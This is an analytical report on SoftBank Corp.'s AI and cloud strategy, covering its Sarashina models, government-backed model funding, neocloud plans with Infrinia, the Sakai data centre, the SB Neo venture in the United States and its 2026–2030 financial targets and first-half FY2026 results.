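SB Intuitions also planned larger models, with a target of about 390 billion parameters by the end of FY2024 and then one trillion. In February 2026, Miyakawa said that the company had gained expertise from developing models of 460 billion parameters, according to SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for Q3 FY2025* (2026). That exceeds the first target but is less than half of the second, and he did not say when the company finished the models.

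Parameter counts are a poor guide to quality. At the same briefing, Miyakawa conceded that Japan's homegrown models "lack competitiveness" against foreign ones. He thought they could catch up by using the large amount of important Japanese data that is not on the web.

The next attempt at a large Japanese model will rely on public money. On 30 June 2026, METI selected a corporate group including SoftBank Corp. for support, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*, reports that the support could reach ¥1 trillion over five years, starting with ¥387.3 billion in FY2026, and that later payments depend on progress.

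The developer, a company named Noetra, plans to train on 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. The government will own that cluster, which will have more than twice as many GPUs as SoftBank Corp. had at the end of 2025. Miyakawa said in August that he would assign people who had built Sarashina to the project. He expected SoftBank Corp.'s own data centres to be used mainly for inference (running finished models for customers) and less for training.

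### A "tech company" with ¥100 billion to spend

In May 2025 Miyakawa linked the AI programme to his long-standing goal of making SoftBank Corp. a "tech company" that spent around ¥100 billion on research and development. He said he had been telling the board about this goal since becoming president, and that the ¥100 billion of upfront investment for FY2025 meant it was "finally being realized". That investment was more than three times the roughly ¥30 billion in annual running costs that the company had planned for generative AI a year earlier.

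When asked whether the sum included depreciation of GPU servers as well as development costs, he did not say. At the same briefing, he described a research project in which SoftBank Corp. would spend about ¥3 billion over two years on samples of a new kind of memory. The company was doing this because he expected the memory in today's AI systems to become a bottleneck as more services searched the web and gathered information before answering. It wanted to own the designs and leave the manufacturing to others.

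The ¥100 billion was closer to an allowance than a research budget. In FY2025, the accounting line that includes it showed a loss well below that amount, and Miyakawa had said from the start that any surplus could go to profit. For FY2026, the company allowed for another ¥100 billion loss, even though it was moving AI businesses that had reached the market into the Enterprise segment. The new sum also covers research outside AI, such as HAPS, aircraft that provide mobile coverage from high altitude, and the finance team said some of it might go unused. The figure alone therefore does not show how much the company spends on AI research. In November 2025, the finance team could not tell investors how much of the research cost the company would recover.

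### From using GPUs to selling them

SoftBank Corp. began selling computing power to outside customers in October 2025, according to its *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q2 FY2025* (2025). Customers rent the chips through a cloud service, and AI startups can choose from three plans based on their stage of business development.

In the same month the company announced a sovereign cloud with the American software company Oracle, for customers that want their data and its handling to stay under Japanese control. The service, called Cloud PF Type A, runs on the Oracle Alloy platform and opened in the carrier's eastern Japanese data centres in April 2026. The company planned to add services based on Sarashina for businesses and local governments from June (SoftBank Corp., 2026). This gives the homegrown models a selling point besides cost, since a customer that cannot send data abroad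 may accept a weaker model.

Miyakawa said in November that the service offers control over data and operations, and that the company hoped to achieve "technological sovereignty" later. Although the data may stay in Japan, SoftBank Corp. still depends on Oracle's software to run the service.

SoftBank Corp. was also selling sovereign cloud services while a sister venture sold American AI. Asked about this in February 2026, Miyakawa said that the two had different positions, with the sovereign cloud and data centres protecting Japan's important information and OpenAI working towards artificial general intelligence. That answer works for customers who need only one of them, but not for a bank or ministry that has both sensitive data and a problem too hard for Sarashina.

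The rental service and the sovereign cloud are part of a larger ambition. In November 2025, Miyakawa said that he did not want to concentrate only on data centres, and that the company should provide "end-to-end cloud services for the GPU era". It could then earn money in several ways from the same chips and buildings. Sbeglia Nin reported in *SoftBank delivers record revenue, maps telco strategy beyond traditional services* that by February 2026 he was talking of using the company's own software to compete with overseas cloud operators. In May he used the industry's name for this model, "Neo Cloud", in SoftBank Corp.'s *Main Q&A at Earnings Results Briefing for FY2025* (2026).

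In 2025 this was still mostly a plan. Miyakawa said potential demand from companies and local governments was extremely strong, but on the same day his finance team called current AI revenue "limited". The Enterprise segment had not yet deployed AI on a full scale. The Distribution segment, which sells computers and software to businesses, often through resellers, had won some AI server deals worth tens of billions of yen. The company forecast combined revenue of about ¥2 trillion for the two segments in FY2025, almost none of it from AI. Miyakawa wanted them to reach about ¥3 trillion, roughly as much as the consumer phone business.

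## What does the plan for 2026 to 2030 promise, and how is it going?

On 11 May 2026 Miyakawa presented a five-year plan under the slogan "Activate AI for Society". It covers the last stage of his 2023 timetable, in which the company is supposed to finish its next-generation social infrastructure and start earning money from it. According to SoftBank Corp.'s *Activating AI for Society* (2026), he expects self-driving vehicles and robots to become common services within five years, and AI computing to shift from training models to inference.

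| | FY2025 result | FY2030 target | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ¥7,038.7 billion | ¥9,000 billion | 5% |
| Operating income | ¥1,042.6 billion | ¥1,700 billion | 10% |
| Net income | ¥550.8 billion | ¥700 billion | 5% |
| Cloud and AI revenue | ¥255.8 billion | double (about ¥512 billion) | 15% |
| Enterprise segment income | ¥192.4 billion | double (about ¥385 billion) | 15% |

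### A modest target for AI

Cloud and AI revenue, which the company began to disclose separately under this plan, was less than 4% of total revenue in FY2025. In August 2026 the company forecast that it would grow by 30% a year through FY2027, to about ¥432 billion (SoftBank Corp., *Summary of Earnings Results Briefing for Q1 FY2026*, 2026). It would then need to grow by only about 6% a year to reach double its FY2025 level by FY2030. Both of the large data centres should be open by then, so a sharp slowdown would be surprising. If the two-year forecast is right, the 2030 target looks easy to beat.

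However, the label also covers ordinary cloud and security services, which the Enterprise segment sold long before it had GPUs to rent out. The finance team was still calling AI revenue "limited" in November 2025, so most of the FY2025 figure probably came from conventional business.

The growth to FY2027 should come more from AI. 李, in *软银Q1营业利润3023亿日元超预期、净利润承压，AI与云业务预计维持30%增长*, reports a revenue target of about ¥174 billion over two years for the Japanese AI data centres, mostly from hosting customers' equipment and supplying computing power. Cloud and AI revenue would rise by ¥176 billion at 30% a year, so the two figures probably describe the same increase. The target excludes security services and the company's own AI software.

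### Where the rest of the profit has to come from

Operating income has to rise by ¥657 billion to reach ¥1.7 trillion. Doubling the Enterprise segment's income would supply ¥192 billion, or 29% of the increase. Meeting the Distribution segment's ¥40 billion target would add less than ¥5 billion. Even if the ¥62.6 billion loss on "other" activities disappeared, about ¥400 billion would still have to come from elsewhere.

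The company has set no FY2030 profit figures for its three other segments. It expects profit in the Consumer segment, the largest, to grow by only 2% in FY2026, and five years at that rate would add about ¥57 billion. Unless a new business such as batteries makes a large profit by 2030, the remaining ¥340 billion or so would have to come from the Financial segment (mainly PayPay) and Media & EC (mainly LY Corporation). Together they earned ¥327 billion in FY2025, so they would have to double their profit too. By this estimate, payments and internet services would contribute more to the plan's profit growth than AI.

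Outside shareholders own much of PayPay and LY Corporation, which helps explain why the company expects net income to rise by only ¥149 billion. According to SoftBank Corp.'s record of the May briefing, one questioner thought ¥800 billion would be a more natural target than ¥700 billion. Management replied that it had tied the target to the dividend and was determined to reach at least ¥700 billion.

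### Renting out chips instead of buildings

SoftBank Corp. wants to become a neocloud, a business that owns GPUs and sells their computing power as a cloud service. In the conventional data-centre business, the owner buys land, builds a data centre and leases it to a big American cloud company, which installs its own chips. Management said this leaves the owner with a low gross margin. By installing the chips and systems itself, SoftBank Corp. hopes to keep the profit that its tenant would otherwise make.

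It would also take on the tenant's risks. A landlord with a long lease gets paid whether or not the chips are in use, while a neocloud has to buy the chips, find customers for them, and earn back the cost before newer models push down the rental price. Higher gross margins are plausible, but the return on investment depends on how fully customers use the machines.

The company's Infrinia AI Cloud OS software automates setting up and running AI models on a GPU cluster, so customers can choose a model and use it without managing the servers. In May, SoftBank Corp. (2026) described it as a core service of its neocloud business, along with GPU rental. According to 李, Infrinia also lets several customers share the same GPUs, which should leave fewer of them idle.

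Management also pointed to Infrinia when someone noted that the rival carriers NTT and KDDI had proposed the same idea of AI infrastructure spread across the country. Management agreed that any telecoms company would naturally think of it, but said that SoftBank Corp. had been working on it for more than five years and had built its own software, Infrinia. That answer is weaker because the software is unfinished. In August it was available in Japan only as a test version, and the company was aiming for a full launch in FY2027 (SoftBank Corp., 2026). KDDI also planned to open its data centre in Sakai at least a year before SoftBank Corp. expects to finish its own.

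SoftBank Corp. announced a collaboration with Microsoft's Japanese arm to widen the choice of AI infrastructure in Japan. Management attributed the collaboration to the computing power that the company could supply immediately from GPUs already installed in the country. Companies worried about sending data across borders were asking for domestic computing power.

### What Sakai is now supposed to be

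Sakai is the centrepiece of the new plan. The company wants the data centre there to have 110 exaflops of computing power, about six times what it had in all its clusters at the end of 2025. Management compared this to 100,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, though it would need fewer of a newer type. The company estimates the machines would draw 140 megawatts. It wants Tomakomai to be several times larger.

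These figures describe what the sites could hold, and the company has not committed to filling them by a given date. Management said it would choose carefully when to speed up investment. In its 2024 chip programme, the company planned to spend ¥150 billion on about 25 exaflops, or about ¥6 billion per exaflop. At that price, 110 exaflops would cost about ¥660 billion before any building work, although newer chips usually do more calculations for the money.

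Miyakawa also wants to use the spare land at Sakai to make batteries from zinc and halogens, which the company can obtain in Japan, whereas lithium-ion batteries depend on imported materials. The company has not yet sold any of these batteries and would use them at its own sites first. It aims for battery revenue of more than ¥100 billion in FY2030, about a fifth of the Cloud and AI target.

Management said in May that it had not decided whether to make AI servers too. Six weeks later, Miyakawa told shareholders that the company would assemble them at Sakai and aimed to start in FY2027, according to SoftBank Corp. (2026).

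AI-RAN, the mobile network run on AI chips, has moved much more slowly. It was supposed to give the carrier a use for the small computing sites in its 2023 design. In May 2026 management said AI-RAN was still in preparation, that full deployment was "further ahead", and that the capital budget had no large sums for it. The company still intends to complete the infrastructure by FY2030, so most of the spending on these sites would have to come late in the plan or from outside the budget.

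### The trillion yen for strategic investment

The company has also published a three-year cash budget that excludes LY Corporation, PayPay and some other businesses. SoftBank Corp.'s *Management Policy and Strategy* gives the period as FY2026 to FY2028, but the company's summary of the May briefing misprints it as "FY2026 to FY2030".

| FY2026 to FY2028 | ¥ trillion |
|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 3.4 |
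| Telecoms capital spending | −1.5 |
| Leases for base-station land and buildings | −0.4 |
| Dividends | −1.3 |
| Cash left over | 0.2 |
| Strategic investment, including AI | −1.0 |
| Still to be financed | −0.8 |

The established business can therefore pay for its network and the dividend, but only about a fifth of the strategic investment. The company says it has "secured" the ¥1 trillion and promises to keep net debt at around two and a half times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which leaves room for some borrowing. Management also said it did not expect to carry all AI investment on its own balance sheet and would bring in partners and outside capital.

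The size of the gap will depend on what the company buys. In May, only ¥0.3 trillion of the ¥1 trillion had a planned use, and the leftover cash would cover most of that. For the remaining ¥0.7 trillion, management mentioned acquisitions and new businesses at Sakai, which it thought would need less than ¥100 billion in total. That is far too little to fill the data centre with chips, so outside funding would probably have to cover many of them.

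The figure for telecoms spending is harder to follow. Management said at the same briefing that capital expenditure would average ¥410 billion a year, up from about ¥325 billion under the last plan, because of submarine cables and sturdier base stations. Three years at that rate come to ¥1.23 trillion, which is ¥270 billion less than the ¥1.5 trillion in the budget. If ¥410 billion is an average over all five years, the figures fit only if spending runs at ¥500 billion a year until FY2028 and then falls to about ¥275 billion a year. It seems more likely that the ¥1.5 trillion includes kinds of spending that the ¥410 billion leaves out, but the company's published answers do not settle the question.

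The dividend on ordinary shares is due to rise slightly for FY2026, and the company aims to keep raising it as profits grow. Management said it would consider paying ¥11 a share if net income reached ¥800 billion.

Investors had shown little enthusiasm by the shareholders' meeting on 23 June. Miyakawa told the meeting that the company was "entering a harvest phase" after its AI investments. Shareholders asked when those investments would pay off and what management would do about the weak share price, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンク株主総会、AI投資は「収穫フェーズ」へ 株価低迷への見解や旺盛な需要を説明* (2026). Dividends had been flat for three years, and the company had not yet opened either of its large data centres.

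### SB Neo and the American market

Nine days after that meeting, SoftBank Corp. and its parent, SoftBank Group, announced SB Neo, a joint company to run a neocloud in the United States. The carrier owns 51% and its parent 49%. SB Neo would sell computing to American cloud companies and other businesses and expand in stages to 10 gigawatts, according to Fierce Network's *SoftBank creates neocloud to serve US enterprises*. That is about 70 times the power planned for the machines at Sakai.

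SB Neo broke with the old division of roles, under which the carrier kept to Japan, and took SoftBank Corp. into a crowded market. *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan* (Chiang, 2026) reports that SB Neo will start operating in FY2027 and is aimed at competing with the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out GPUs.

The company thinks electricity will be its advantage. A spokesperson cited the "clear prospect" of using SoftBank Group's 10 gigawatts of energy infrastructure, according to Fierce Network's *SoftBank's AI ambitions take shape around power, compute and cloud*. Power is scarce enough for this to be a real advantage, but SoftBank Group controls the supply and was still working to secure the full amount in July. SB Neo's success will depend partly on the terms SoftBank Group, one of its owners, sets for supplying the power,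 and those terms also matter to the carrier's minority shareholders.

SoftBank Corp. is considering non-recourse loans for the project, which would let lenders claim the project's assets if it fails but not pursue the carrier for any remaining debt. 李 reports that the company plans to borrow project by project as orders come in, prioritizing customers who sign long-term contracts. This would protect the carrier's balance sheet quite well, although lenders usually want the owners to put in some of their own money.

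Between April and June 2026, SoftBank Corp. invested $1 billion (about ¥160 billion) in preferred interests in SB Energy, an American power developer backed by SoftBank Group. The carrier said it invested to collaborate on the American neocloud. In July it agreed to sell the interests for a base price of $1.5 billion, which independent valuations could still change.

A 50% gain within a few months is an excellent result, but if SoftBank Corp. needed the stake to work with SB Energy, as it had said, it is not obvious why it could do without the stake by July. The investment was larger than the whole GPU programme of 2024, and the company had not mentioned it in its May summary of the plan. On 31 July SoftBank Corp. announced another ¥100 billion investment, in the retailer Seven & i, to which it will supply AI and robots. Management has a lot of freedom in how it uses the unassigned part of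 the strategic budget, and it started spending on this scale almost immediately.

By November the American plan looked less certain. The week before Miyakawa spoke to investors, the Democrats had done well in the midterm elections and several opponents of data-centre construction had won. He told investors that the big changes in the United States would not be especially good for the company. Worldwide demand for AI data centres was still strong, he said, and SB Neo's business might start in other countries first if conditions in America became too bad. *软银公司为美国AI数据中心市场可能降温做准备，或转向其他市场寻求增长* (2026), which 新浪网 reposted from the Chinese news site Jiemian, reports these remarks but relies on another report that it does not name.

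SoftBank Corp.'s parent, SoftBank Group, reported a net loss of ¥768 billion for April to September 2026, due in part to a loss of about ¥600 billion on its American AI data-centre business, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *ソフトバンクGが7680億円の大赤字 AIに巨額投資の孫正義氏だがアメリカでデータセンター建設に逆風*. SoftBank Corp. itself made a net profit of ¥364.5 billion in the same six months.

### The first half of FY2026

The carrier published its results on 9 November. Revenue rose 11.7% to ¥3.80 trillion and operating income rose 2.1% to ¥642.1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank's cloud and AI revenue jumps 37%*. 东方财富网's *软银上调全年盈利预测 上半年收入和营业利润双双创下历史新高* (2026) puts Cloud and AI revenue at ¥163.8 billion, though it mistakenly attributes the results to SoftBank Group.

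That is 4.3% of total revenue, so the line is still small, but it is growing faster than the company forecast. Growth was 31% in the first quarter and 37% over the half, which implies roughly 40% in the second quarter. The Financial segment's profit grew even faster, rising 74% to ¥67.0 billion. This fits the plan, which depends heavily on PayPay.

The company raised its forecasts for the full year.

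| FY2026 | Forecast, May | Forecast, November |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ¥7,500 billion | ¥7,900 billion |
| Operating income | ¥1,100 billion | ¥1,160 billion |
| Net income | ¥560 billion | ¥610 billion |

Part of the increase in net income comes from selling the SB Energy stake. At the base price, the gain would be $500 million, or about ¥80 billion, before tax. After tax at around 30%, that could account for the whole ¥50 billion increase, so the new net income forecast is weak evidence that the underlying business is doing better than planned. The company left its dividend forecast at ¥8.8.

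To reach the new operating income forecast, the company needs to earn about 25% more in the second half than it did a year earlier. Higher phone prices should help. Management expected them to bring in several tens of billions of yen in FY2026, nearly all of it in the second half. It also forecast that monthly revenue per mobile customer would be about ¥200 higher than a year before.
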